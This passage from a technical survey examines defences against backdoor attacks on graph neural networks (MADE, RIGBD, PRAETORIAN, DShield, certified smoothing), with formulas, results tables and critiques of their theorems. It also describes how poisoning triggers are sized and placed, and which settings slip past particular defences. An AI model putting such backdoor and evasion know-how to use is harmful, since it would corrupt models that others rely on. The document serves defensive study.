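
The effect of these errors depends on what the defender does with the isolated graphs. If the defender deletes all 50, the poisoned graphs left behind matter most. Isolation by loss leaves 31 poisoned graphs among the remaining 950, or 3.3%, while homophily and loss together leave nine, or 0.9%. Even that may be too many, because four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded nearly every time with only 0.5% of the images poisoned. Deleting nine clean graphs by mistake matters less, because it removes less than 1% of the clean data.

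If the defender unlearns the isolated graphs instead, the wrongly isolated ones matter most. The unlearning formula subtracts one average from another, so with 50 isolated graphs and 950 others, each isolated graph has as much weight as 19 of the others. This helps explain why unlearning a few poisoned graphs can undo the effect of many that were missed. But unlearning the 31 clean graphs isolated by loss pushes the network away from their correct labels with as much combined weight as 589 of the other graphs, compared with 171 for nine such errors.

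Isolating more graphs is therefore reasonable before deletion but risky before unlearning. If the defender uses homophily and loss to isolate 25 graphs, the wrongly isolated ones have the weight of about 100 ordinary graphs, and isolating 100 raises this to about 470. Li and colleagues saw the same trade-off on images, where isolating more reduced attack success further but also lowered clean accuracy.

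In practice, the defender does not know that 50 graphs are poisoned, or whether any are. If none are, every isolated graph is an error. The defender can reduce the harm from these errors by giving suspicious samples less weight instead of removing them. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) does this for node classification. When there are no triggers, the weights are nearly equal, and accuracy is about the same as for an ordinary GCN.

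### Masks for suspicious edges

To limit the damage done by unlearning, MADE weakens the trigger inside the graph and keeps the rest. This requires finding the trigger, which is harder in graphs than in images. Gradients in a backdoored image classifier reveal the trigger's pixels, but Lin and colleagues found that gradients for trigger nodes and clean nodes are similar in size.

Methods that explain a prediction by identifying the part of the graph responsible for it are also inconsistent at finding triggers. In examples from *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024), one such method recovered all six trigger edges in a MUTAG molecule, but it returned a mix of trigger and clean parts for a protein and missed most of the trigger edges in a DBLP graph. The paper therefore combines seven measures of the explanation process to flag poisoned graphs.

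MADE learns where to look. In each layer, a small trainable projection turns the vector of node $i$ into a new vector $p_i$. Lin and colleagues chose a projection because the features of trigger nodes vary in only a few directions, while those of clean nodes vary in many. The network then masks the edges in three steps:

1. Score each node by the average cosine similarity between its projected vector and those of its neighbours.
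2. Treat the 90% of nodes with the highest scores as clean, and leave every edge between two clean nodes at full strength.
3. Multiply every other edge by $\operatorname{sim}(p_i, p_j)$, so that messages between dissimilar nodes count for less.

The 90% setting limits how much of a trigger the masks can weaken. In a 16-node graph from the AIDS dataset, only one or two nodes fall outside the clean group, so a trigger with more nodes than that can keep some of its edges at full strength.

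For a graph in the suspect set, training minimises the probability of its label $y$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(f(A, X, m)\big)_y,$$

where $A$ holds the edges, $X$ the node features and $m$ the masks. For a graph in the clean set, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cln}} = \operatorname{CE}\big(f(A,X,m),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|f(A,X,m) - f(A,X)\big\|_2.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the second keeps the output for clean graphs nearly the same with and without masks. The experiments use $\lambda = 5$. The network also masks each test graph, so it can weaken a trigger in training and at test time.

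MADE's loss for suspects also differs usefully from that of anti-backdoor learning, because its gradient shrinks as the predicted probability of the suspect's label approaches zero. Anti-backdoor learning increases the cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit, so it keeps updating the network even after the network has stopped predicting that label. MADE's loss thus has a similar effect to the selective unlearning of Chen and colleagues.

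### Results for graph classification

Lin and colleagues tested a GCN, GraphSAGE and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They used the same attack and 10% poisoning rate as in the isolation test. The table shows results averaged over the three networks, with all accuracies measured on clean test graphs after training on poisoned data.

| Dataset | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: anti-backdoor learning | Attack success: MADE | Clean accuracy: no defence | Clean accuracy: anti-backdoor learning | Clean accuracy: MADE |
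|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.9% | 33.0% | 2.7% | 96.4% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| PROTEINS | 100% | 46.4% | 0% | 68.4% | 48.6% | 71.8% |
| PROTEINS_full | 98.3% | 40.5% | 0% | 71.6% | 50.7% | 69.5% |
| ENZYMES | 100% | 26.7% | 0% | 35.6% | 16.7% | 39.6% |

Among the other defences, pruning neurons that are highly sensitive to small changes and dropping edges at random both left attack success above 98% on every dataset. Fine-tuning on the graphs that MADE classified as clean left it between 32% and 91%.

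MADE lowers accuracy only slightly on average, and on two datasets accuracy is higher than without a defence. The largest drop for a single network is ten percentage points, for the GAT on PROTEINS_full.

#### Networks that always give the same label

Some of the comparison figures probably come from networks that no longer distinguished between the classes. Anti-backdoor learning has an accuracy of 16.67% on ENZYMES with all three networks, which is what a network would score by giving every graph the same label, since the dataset has six equally common classes. A network that never predicts the target label has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate is weak evidence of a successful defense unless accuracy is also good.

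The results for the undefended networks on PROTEINS raise a similar doubt. The GCN and GraphSAGE both have an accuracy of 66.42% and an attack success rate of 100%. A GCN that removes edges between dissimilar nodes has an accuracy of 33.57% and an attack success rate of 0%. The two accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the undefended networks always predicted the target label and the defended one never did. The trigger would then have had no effect to defend against. The GAT result is more convincing because the GAT correctly classified 72% of clean PROTEINS graphs and the attack still succeeded every time.

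#### Which parts of MADE matter

To test the masks, Lin and colleagues trained a GCN with anti-backdoor learning on the suspect and clean sets that MADE had isolated. This removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy sharply, while MADE kept accuracy high on all four datasets, so better isolation alone is not enough. However, the masks may not explain the whole difference, because MADE also uses the gentler loss for suspects. A fairer test would use that loss without the masks.

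MADE also kept attack success below 8% on AIDS at poisoning rates from 5% to 20%, and accuracy fell by less than 3% at the highest rate. On PROTEINS_full, attack success with MADE was close to zero for networks with two to four layers and for hidden layers of 64 to 256 units.

All the graph classification results use a single attack, the one Lin and colleagues used to show that homophily separates poisoned graphs from clean ones.

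### Node classification

For node classification, MADE scores each node using the part of the graph within two edges of it. It compares predicted labels instead of features, because a node with a trigger often gets a different label from its neighbours. It then cuts every edge that touches a suspect node, without learning any masks.

This test used the UGBA attack, which makes trigger nodes resemble the nodes they attach to, so comparing features would be less likely to expose them. The figures are again averages over three networks.

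| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MADE | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, MADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.3% | 1.7% | 80.4% | 76.4% |
| PubMed | 82.6% | 3.3% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 64.8% | 0.02% | 62.1% | 59.7% |
| Flickr | 85.3% | 0.3% | 44.0% | 41.0% |

The averages hide some larger losses. GraphSAGE on Cora falls from 79.3% to 64.9%, and the GCN on PubMed from 81.9% to 71.7%.

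Newer defences for node classification still combine ordinary training with unlearning. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), for example, trains the model on the labels of nodes that seem clean and penalises it for predicting the attacker's target label on suspect nodes.

### Later defences for graph classification

In *DShield*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) detect poisoned samples without relying on the loss. They train one network on the given labels and another without labels, then compare how the two represent each sample. A relabelled sample resembles the target class in the first network but not in the second. For attacks that leave the labels correct, they look for samples whose prediction depends too heavily on certain attributes. They then remove the suspected samples and train a new network.

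Yu and colleagues designed DShield mainly for node classification and adapted it to graph classification on three datasets. They consider attacks on graph classifiers similar to those on image classifiers, and say that image defences can handle them. MADE's results suggest otherwise, since neither anti-backdoor learning nor neuron pruning transferred well to graphs.

*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) tested DShield and four other defences on two sets of molecules. Without a defence, Xi and colleagues' attack succeeded 73% of the time on one set and 66% on the other. DShield reduced the success rate to 42% and 41%. Across all five defences, it stayed between 37% and 49%. PGNNCert, the certified defence that splits every graph among many models, was among the best at 37% and 38%, even though its certificate does not cover relabelled graphs. The test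 did not include MADE, but the attack remained far more effective against these five defences than MADE's near-zero figures might suggest.

The same paper proposes checking the chemistry of each molecule before it enters the training set. This stops much of the poison from attacks that ignore chemistry, but not the paper's own attack, which takes chemistry into account and still works when the defender adds later defences.

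A defender who has some clean graphs can repair a network that is already backdoored. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) first fine-tunes a copy of the network on the clean graphs. It then trains the backdoored network to match that copy's attention, a measure of which parts of the graph matter most in each layer. In tests on four datasets with three attacks, this method outperformed three other defences. It also works with public graphs from a different source, but less well.

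## Finding poisoned nodes by dropping edges, and training against them

In node classification, the attacker usually adds a few new nodes to one large graph as a trigger and attaches them to an existing node, called the poisoned node. The attacker then gives the poisoned node the target label and repeats this for many nodes. Whatever the trigger looks like, it can influence the poisoned node only through the edges that join them. If those edges are removed, the graph neural network should predict the label it would have given without the trigger.

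*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces RIGBD, a defence based on this observation. RIGBD trains a network on the poisoned graph, drops edges at random, and flags the nodes whose predictions change most. It then trains a second network to avoid the target label on the flagged nodes.

### Why one edge at a time is not enough

The first experiment used OGBN-Arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, with 565 triggers from DPGBA, an attack that trains its triggers against an outlier detector until they look like ordinary nodes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed each node's neighbours one at a time and recorded how much the backdoored model's prediction changed. Removing a trigger edge usually changed the prediction far more than removing a clean edge.

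Testing every edge separately fails when two edges join the trigger to the node. Removing either one leaves the other in place, so most trigger edges look no different from clean ones. It is also slow. On OGBN-Arxiv, it took 42.56 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten rounds of random dropping.

### The score

Let $\mathbf{p}_i$ be the backdoored network's prediction for node $i$ on the full graph, with a probability for each class. In each of $K$ rounds, the defender drops every edge independently with probability $\beta$ and computes a new prediction $\mathbf{p}_i^k$. The node's score is

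$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}\left(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{p}_i^k\right),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. The main experiments use $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$.

The network that computes these scores is a GCN with one change. An ordinary GCN combines a node's own vector with those of its neighbours, while this one uses only the neighbours:

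$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2} A\, \tilde{D}^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $A$ records the edges, $\tilde{D}$ the nodes' degrees and $W^{(l)}$ the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear activation function. The node's own vector is left out because it would gain weight whenever neighbours disappeared, which would shift the predictions for clean nodes too. If a round drops all of a node's edges, the defender restores them, because the network would otherwise have no neighbour vectors from which to compute a prediction.

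### An example with four clean edges and one trigger edge

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the poisoned node a 99% probability of the target class with the trigger and 5% without it. These probabilities are only for illustration. Each round without the trigger edge then adds

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.05} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.95} \approx 2.91$$

to the score, and the other rounds add almost nothing.

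At $\beta = 0.5$, the trigger edge drops out in half of the rounds, but in one round out of 32 all five edges drop out and the defender restores them. The trigger is therefore absent in 15 of 32 rounds, or about 9.4 rounds out of 20, and the expected score is about 27. A clean node whose leading probability moved from 95% to 90% in every round would score only 0.33.

The measured gap is similar. With ten rounds on Cora, poisoned nodes scored 12.70 on average, while clean nodes with one to three edges scored between 0.51 and 0.66. The example would give about 13.6 for ten rounds. The gap was smaller on three graphs whose edges mostly join nodes of different classes. On one of them, Texas, poisoned nodes scored 4.10 and clean nodes with two edges scored 1.48.

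The next table shows how often the trigger is completely absent for a node with four clean edges.

| Drop rate $\beta$ | Rounds without the trigger, one trigger edge | Rounds without the trigger, two trigger edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 28% |

With two trigger edges and $\beta = 0.5$, the trigger still disappears in nearly five of 20 rounds, so random dropping can find nodes that the edge-by-edge test misses. The first column also fits the experiments on OGBN-Arxiv, where the share of poisoned nodes found rose as $\beta$ increased from 0.1 to 0.7 and fell slightly at 0.9. At 0.9, all five edges drop out in 59% of rounds, and the defender has to restore them all, including the trigger.

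This rule can miss a node whose edges all lead to the trigger. No round removes the trigger completely, so the node may get a low score.

### What the theorems prove

Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove three theorems and say the method is theoretically guaranteed to separate poisoned nodes from clean ones. They assume that a node's features come from a distribution that depends on its label, that the features are independent, and that no feature exceeds $B$ in absolute value.

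The first theorem is that dropping edges at random does not change a single layer's expected output for a clean node, before the nonlinear step. Each neighbour is equally likely to be kept, so the expected average over the kept neighbours equals the average over all of them.

The second theorem limits how far the output $\mathbf{h}_i^k$ in one round can stray from the expected output:

$$P\left(\left\|\mathbf{h}_i^k - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{h}_i]\right\|_2 \ge t\right) \le 2M \exp\left(-\frac{d_k\, t^2}{2\rho^2 B^2 M}\right).$$

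Here $d_k$ is the number of neighbours that survive the round, $M$ is the number of features, and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The third theorem gives $K\beta$ as the expected number of rounds in which a single trigger edge drops out. This is 10 in the example, slightly more than the 9.4 rounds that remain after the defender restores isolated nodes.

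None of the theorems gives a lower bound on a poisoned node's score, so they do not prove that the scores separate poisoned nodes from clean ones. The averaging argument in the first theorem also applies to poisoned nodes, and the paper acknowledges that their vectors are stable too. It attributes the large change in their predictions to the final classifier's sensitivity to the trigger, which it shows by experiment. The third theorem covers how often the trigger edge disappears but assumes that the prediction then changes a lot.

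Even for clean nodes, the second theorem is weak on sparse graphs. The distance on the left cannot exceed $2\rho B\sqrt{M}$, and at that distance the bound is $2M e^{-2d_k}$. Cora has 1,443 features, so the bound is below 1 only if at least four neighbours remain after edges are dropped. The average node in Cora has about four edges and keeps two of them, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

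### Choosing the suspects

The defender sorts the labelled nodes by score and takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the target class. They then go down the list until two nodes in a row have a different label, and flag every node above that pair. If the target class is B and the labels in order are B, B, B, A, B, B, A, A, the defender flags the first six nodes, including the one labelled A.

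Unlike anti-backdoor learning, this rule does not need a preset number of samples to isolate. It flags at least one node even in a clean graph, but it normally stops soon after. If the labels at the top of the list were in random order, it would flag about 1.5 nodes on average with seven equally common classes, and five with two. In tests on six clean graphs, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points.

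### Training against the target label

The second network can have any architecture and may use the nodes' own features. If $V_s$ is the set of suspects, $V_L$ the set of labelled nodes and $y_t$ the target class, training minimises

$$\sum_{i \in V_s} \log f(v_i)_{y_t} + \sum_{j \in V_L \setminus V_s} \text{CE}\left(f(v_j), y_j\right),$$

where $f(v_i)_{y_t}$ is the probability of the target class and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The first sum pushes that probability down for the suspects while the triggers are still attached. A clean node from another class does little harm there, because its own label also calls for a low probability of the target class.

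The term for suspects has the same form as in anti-backdoor learning, but sums over them instead of averaging. Each suspect therefore has about as much weight as one ordinary node, so a wrongly suspected node does less harm than it would if the term were averaged over a small set of suspects.

Deleting the suspected nodes would be simpler, but some triggers also work on a model trained on clean data. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora without triggers, DPGBA's triggers still produced the target label 34.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for a random guess among seven classes. These triggers imitate the usual neighbours of nodes in the target class. Training against the target label can reduce this effect, but neither deletion nor a training certificate would rule it out.

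#### Missed nodes

The defender has to find surprisingly few of the poisoned nodes. With only two rounds and $\beta = 0.1$ on OGBN-Arxiv, RIGBD found 17.4% of them (about 98 of 565), yet the attack success rate fell to 1.86%. Deleting the same nodes and training normally instead left the rate at around 80%.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues say this is because the missed triggers affect the network less and resemble the ones the defender found. The first explanation does not fit this test well. With two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$, a single trigger edge has only a 19% chance of being dropped at least once, which is close to the share of nodes found. The defender probably missed the other nodes by chance, and many of their triggers may have been just as effective as the ones it found.

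The loss doesn't explain the result by itself either. If the network responded to every trigger the same way, the 467 missed nodes would outweigh the 98 suspects, and training would preserve the backdoor. Perhaps the second network learns the missed nodes' labels from their own features instead of from the triggers, but no experiment has tested this.

### Results

The experiments covered six graphs. Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and OGBN-Arxiv are citation networks, Physics links scientists who wrote papers together, and Flickr links related images. The attacks were DPGBA, UGBA and the attack of Xi and colleagues, and all used three-node triggers. Between 40 and 565 training nodes carried a trigger. The test nodes came from a separate part of each graph, and half of them received triggers.

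The table shows the results for DPGBA. Precision is the share of suspects that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned nodes that are suspects. Both networks trained on poisoned data.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RIGBD | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, RIGBD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.7% | 0.01% | 83.3% | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
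| Citeseer | 100% | 0.33% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 100% | 97.4% |
| PubMed | 98.6% | 0.03% | 85.2% | 84.6% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| Physics | 100% | 0.21% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Flickr | 90.8% | 0% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 100% | 97.9% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 95.6% | 0% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 93.9% | 90.5% |

With RIGBD, none of the three attacks succeeded more than 0.34% of the time, and accuracy was at most 1.1 percentage points below the undefended network's. Precision was always above 90%. The paper states that recall was always above 80%, but its table lists 69.5% for Xi and colleagues' attack on Flickr.

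An earlier defence that removes outlier nodes stopped the two older attacks on all six graphs but left DPGBA's success rate above 90%. Anti-backdoor learning reduced DPGBA's success rate to between 11% and 87%.

The results held when the second network was a GAT or GraphSAGE, with attack success of at most 0.44%. They also held for single-node triggers and for 10 to 320 poisoned nodes. On the three graphs whose edges mostly join different classes, attack success was at most 3.7%.

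In the ablation tests on OGBN-Arxiv, dropping edges one at a time worked about as well as random dropping when one edge joined each trigger to its node, but failed when there were two. Training against the suspected poisoned nodes always worked better than deleting them.

### Triggers without an edge to drop

RIGBD depends on finding an edge whose removal changes the prediction. If the attacker hides the trigger in the node's own features, there is no such edge, and the network that computes the scores does not use those features. The second network may use them, so it could still learn the backdoor. Jin and colleagues make a similar criticism of defences that look for unstable predictions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that adding fake accounts to a social network is more practical for an attacker than editing someone else's attributes. This is true of many platforms, but not of a user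 who edits their own profile.

Clean-label attacks are also difficult to detect, because the poisoned nodes already belong to the target class and the model may still predict that class without the trigger. RIGBD is meant for attacks that relabel nodes, while DShield, by Yu and colleagues, addresses both kinds.

### Random dropping as a detector and as a vote

Certified smoothing, including the subsampling certificate, also drops edges at random, but it drops them from the test graph and proves a guarantee about the vote among the resulting copies. RIGBD uses its copies only to look for poisoned training nodes. Its final prediction comes from one network run on the whole test graph, including every trigger edge, so there is no vote margin from which to derive a certificate. There is also no bound on how much a missed poisoned node could change the second network's weights.

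Zhang, Lin and colleagues included smoothing as a baseline. The table gives its results against DPGBA.

| Drop rate | Copies that keep a single trigger edge | Attack success, PubMed | Clean accuracy, PubMed | Attack success, OGBN-Arxiv | Clean accuracy, OGBN-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 98.6% | 85.2% | 95.6% | 65.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 48.8% | 85.4% | 41.2% | 58.4% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 36.3% | 85.0% | 32.8% | 56.7% |
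| 0.8 | 20% | 27.1% | 85.7% | 23.4% | 54.5% |

Attack success stays close to the share of copies that keep the trigger edge. A majority vote over many copies should lower it, because at a drop rate of 0.8 the trigger would influence only a fifth of the votes. The baseline may have combined too few copies, so the comparison probably understates how well smoothing can defend on PubMed.

The drop rate $\beta$ also determines whether a vote could be certified. Suppose the trigger consists of new nodes and is joined to the test node by $a$ edges. A share $\beta^a of the copies loses all of these edges, so the trigger does not affect their votes. The usual proof needs this share to exceed one half, which is impossible at $\beta = 0.5$ even for one edge. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* uses this same rate for its smoothing baseline. At $\beta = 0.8$, a nearly unanimous vote could be certified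 against three edges, however many nodes the trigger has.

### Internal correlation and external influence

PRAETORIAN, the defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, looks for the trigger nodes as well as the nodes they are attached to. It is based on the idea that a trigger needs a strong influence to change a prediction. The attacker can spread this influence over several nodes or concentrate it in one or two, and PRAETORIAN has a separate score for each case.

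The internal-correlation score measures how predictable a node is from its surroundings. The defender trains an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, to fill in hidden node features from the rest of the graph. If $x_i$ holds the true features and $x'_i$ the reconstruction, the score is

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\left(1 - \cos(x_i, x'_i)\right)^{\gamma}},$$

with $\gamma = 3$. Triggers repeat a distinctive pattern, so their nodes tend to be easy to reconstruct.

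The external-influence score measures how much a node matters to its neighbours. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, hides the features of node $i$, and compares the neighbours' predictions before ($\mathbf{q}_j$) and after ($\mathbf{q}'_j$):

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j \sim i} D(\mathbf{q}_j, \mathbf{q}'_j), \qquad D = \text{KL} + \text{JS}.$$

The sum is over the node's $n_i$ neighbours, and JS is a symmetric, bounded variant of the KL divergence. This is similar to RIGBD, except that the defender hides one node at a time instead of dropping many edges at once.

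PRAETORIAN adds the two scores, giving more weight to the one that finds more suspicious nodes on its own. It then spreads the totals along the edges from trigger nodes to labelled nodes. If the totals do not form two distinct groups, it flags nothing. If they do, it places the cut-off at the largest gap near the top of the list and searches around the flagged nodes for the triggers.

The defence trains the final network with two loss terms. The first is the ordinary training loss on the graph without the flagged nodes. The second lowers the probability of the target class for the poisoned and trigger nodes. Only deleting the flagged nodes and retraining left an average attack success rate of 66%, so detection alone is not enough for this defence either.

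#### A theorem about influence

PRAETORIAN comes with a theorem too. Suppose one trigger node alone shifts the network's output by 1, another alone also shifts it by 1, and both together shift it by 5. The individual effects add up to 2, and the remaining 3 come from the combination. In general, the total shift $\Delta$ is the sum of an individual part $EI$ and a joint part $IC$. If $\|\Delta\| \ge \Theta$, the triangle inequality gives

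$$\|EI\| \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Theta \quad \text{or} \quad \|IC\| \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Theta.$$

This holds for any trigger with a total effect of at least $\Theta$. However, PRAETORIAN does not measure either part exactly, because that would require testing every subset of trigger nodes. The internal-correlation score doesn't involve the classifier. A trigger could have a strong joint effect on the classifier and still be hard to reconstruct, so the theorem does not guarantee detection.

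The experiments do support using both scores. The table shows attack success on OGBN-Arxiv.

| Attack | No defence | Internal correlation only | External influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 47.3% | 0.03% | 48.6% | 0.03% |
| Xi and colleagues' attack | 93.7% | 96.0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| UGBA | 99.0% | 0.16% | 99.1% | 0.05% |
| DPGBA | 92.3% | 0.02% | 92.7% | 0% |

Across four attacks on four datasets, PRAETORIAN identified poisoned nodes with 98.5% precision and 94.6% recall, and trigger nodes with 98.6% precision and 91.2% recall.

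Computing the scores is slow, however, because the defender has to hide the nodes one by one. On OGBN-Arxiv, this took 26 minutes, whereas RIGBD's ten rounds of edge dropping took a fraction of a second.

### Two different results for RIGBD

In the same tests, the average attack success rate was 55.4% with RIGBD, 0.55% with PRAETORIAN and 85.0% without a defence. Average clean accuracy was 66.4% with RIGBD and 68.8% with PRAETORIAN, compared with 69.5% for a network trained on clean data.

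These figures for RIGBD differ greatly from those in the original paper. The table compares attack success with RIGBD in both papers for the attacks and datasets they share. All triggers had three nodes.

| Attack | Dataset | Poisoned nodes, original and later test | RIGBD, original test | RIGBD, later test | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues' attack | Cora | 40, 10 | 0% | 57.7% | 0.4% |
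| Xi and colleagues' attack | PubMed | 160, 40 | 0.01% | 77.9% | 0.3% |
| Xi and colleagues' attack | Flickr | 160, 160 | 0% | 44.7% | 0% |
| Xi and colleagues' attack | OGBN-Arxiv | 565, 565 | 0.01% | 94.6% | 0% |
| UGBA | Cora | 40, 10 | 0.01% | 92.5% | 0.9% |
| UGBA | PubMed | 160, 40 | 0.01% | 95.5% | 3.7% |
| UGBA | Flickr | 160, 160 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UGBA | OGBN-Arxiv | 565, 565 | 0.01% | 0% | 0.05% |
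| DPGBA | Cora | 40, 10 | 0.01% | 75.5% | 0.2% |
| DPGBA | PubMed | 160, 40 | 0.03% | 95.9% | 2.2% |
| DPGBA | Flickr | 160, 160 | 0% | 85.7% | 0% |
| DPGBA | OGBN-Arxiv | 565, 565 | 0% | 61.5% | 0% |

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* attributes the gap to RIGBD's sensitivity to attack strength, but it is inconsistent about whether weak or strong attacks are the problem. It first describes RIGBD as brittle against weaker attacks, then attributes the gap to strong attacks whose dense triggers survive the loss of some edges. As evidence, it reports that attack success for UGBA rose from 0.44% to 92.44% when the number of poisoned nodes fell from 40 to 10 and a pruning threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.1. Both settings changed at once, so the test can't separate their effects.

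The number of poisoned nodes can't fully explain the gap, because both papers used the same number on Flickr and on OGBN-Arxiv, and four of the six results there still differ widely. The original paper also tested DPGBA on Cora with only ten poisoned nodes, and RIGBD reduced attack success to 0.05%.

Extra trigger edges may account for some of the difference. In the later tests on OGBN-Arxiv, DPGBA joined each trigger to its node with three edges. For a node with four clean edges, only about 12% of rounds would drop all three at $\beta = 0.5$, and about one such node in 12 would never lose its trigger in 20 rounds. That would lower the scores, but most poisoned nodes should still stand out in at least one round. Extra edges cannot explain the difference on Cora, where DPGBA used a single edge.

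Other papers do not settle the disagreement. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) calls RIGBD's performance state-of-the-art. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists it among existing defences, which it criticises for often removing many clean nodes or failing to eliminate the trigger's effect. The first criticism does not fit RIGBD's main results on the six graphs, where at least 90% of the suspected nodes were poisoned, although the share was lower in some of the original paper's other tests, such as 70% on Texas. The second fits the later results. A defender who wants to rely on RIGBD would have to test it on their own graph against attacks with different numbers of poisoned nodes and trigger edges.

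## Trigger sizes covered and accuracy lost, compared

A certificate is useful only if it covers the triggers attackers use and leaves the classifier accurate. For node classifiers, certificates for the test graph easily cover the published trigger sizes. For graph classifiers, they cover the smaller triggers but not the 13-node one on Twitter. Certificates for the training data do worse on both tasks.

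### What attackers use

The table lists settings from published attacks and from later tests of them.

| Attack | Task | Trigger nodes | Node pairs among them | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Bitcoin | graph | 3 | 3 | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Twitter | graph | 13, also 19 | 78, 171 | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, COLLAB | graph | 15 | 105 | 5% |
| Yang and colleagues, six datasets | graph | 3 to 5 | 3 to 10 | about 10% |
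| Xi and colleagues' attack, in later tests | graph | 5 in *GraphProt* | 10 | 5% to 20% in *MADE* |
| Xi and colleagues' attack, UGBA and DPGBA, in tests of RIGBD and PRAETORIAN | node | 3, all new | 3 | 10 to 565 nodes |

In node classification, a few hundred poisoned nodes can be a tiny share of the graph: 565 nodes are 0.3% of OGBN-Arxiv.

The triggers on Twitter and COLLAB are large because their size is 20% of the average graph size. When a graph has fewer nodes than the trigger, Zhang and colleagues replace the whole graph with the trigger. None of the original structure remains, so it makes little sense to require that the label stay the same.

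A certificate has to allow for changes to all 78 node pairs in a 13-node trigger, although inserting the trigger at random nodes changes only about 38. An attacker could change fewer by choosing nodes that already have many edges among them, but on Twitter this reduced the attack success rate from 0.82 to 0.28, the same as on graphs without a trigger. Choosing the nodes with the fewest edges also lowered the rate, to 0.55, so the number of changed pairs isn't the only factor. On Bitcoin and COLLAB, the choice of nodes made little difference.

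### The defences side by side

In the next table, a budget counts as useful if at least half of the test inputs are both classified correctly and certified for it. This is a low bar, since a classifier that always gives the same label meets it when there are two equally common classes. The GNNCert figures are from a rerun on Cora-ML by Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *AuditVotes*, which also proposes an improvement, described below. A dash means there is no matching figure.

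| Defence and test data | Proof covers | Budget counts | Largest useful budget (certified accuracy) | Accuracy without, with | Work per answer | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsampling, Twitter | test graph | node pairs | 5 at most | 0.71, 0.71 | 100 predictions | partly: theoretical limit |
| GNNCert, Cora-ML | test graph | edges | 7 (65%) | –, 0.68 | 20 predictions | yes |
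| Fixed parts, backdoored BITCOIN model | test graph | edges plus nodes | 13 (58%) | 0.73, – | 50 predictions | yes |
| AGNNCert, graph classification | test graph | edges plus nodes | 10 (about 60%) | 0.75, 0.75 on PROTEINS | 30 or 300 predictions | yes |
| AGNNCert, node classification | test graph | edges plus nodes | 200 (about 70%) | 0.73, 0.70 on Cora-ML | at least 400 predictions | partly: accuracy is for fewer parts |
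| AuditVotes, Cora-ML | test graph | added edges | 20 (71%) | –, 0.75 | 10,000 predictions | partly: additions only |
| GraphProt-R, AIDS | test graph | nodes | none (36%) | 3.9 points lower on average | 1,000 predictions | no: trigger size unclear |
| Noise on edges, MUTAG | both | pairs per graph, and graphs | 10 pairs in each of 5 graphs (55%) | – | 1,000 models | no: assumes correct labels |
| PGNNCert, PROTEINS | training data | edges plus nodes | 5 in the whole training set (52%) | –, 0.74 | 60 models | no: assumes correct labels |
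| Bagging, PROTEINS | training data | graphs | fewer than 5 (21% at 5) | –, 0.76 | – | yes, with other training certificates |
| ST-GPA for labels, Cora-ML | training data | labels | 40 at most | 0.79, 0.80 | 80 models | no: labels only |
| ST-GPA for edges, Cora-ML | both | edges | 400 at most | 0.79, 0.76 | 800 models | no: edges only |
| Exact label certificate, two-class Cora-ML | training data | labels | 1 of 20 (79%) | – | 1 model and a solver | no: labels only |
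| Kernel feature certificate, two-class Cora-ML | both | a norm for each suspect node | – | – | 1 model and a solver | no: suspects must be known |
| RAB, MNIST | training data | a norm | none (25% at most) | 0.93, 0.93 | 1,000 models | no: images |
| Bagging with noise, MNIST-17 | both | images and norms | none at 2% of images (above 45%) | – | up to 10,000 models | no: images |
| Deep partition aggregation, CIFAR-10 | training data | images | 9 (50%) | –, 0.70 | 50 models | no: images |
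| Differential privacy, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | both | images and a norm | – | – | many models | no: images |

The defender trains the models once and reuses them for every answer, but must repeat the predictions in the upper rows for each new graph.

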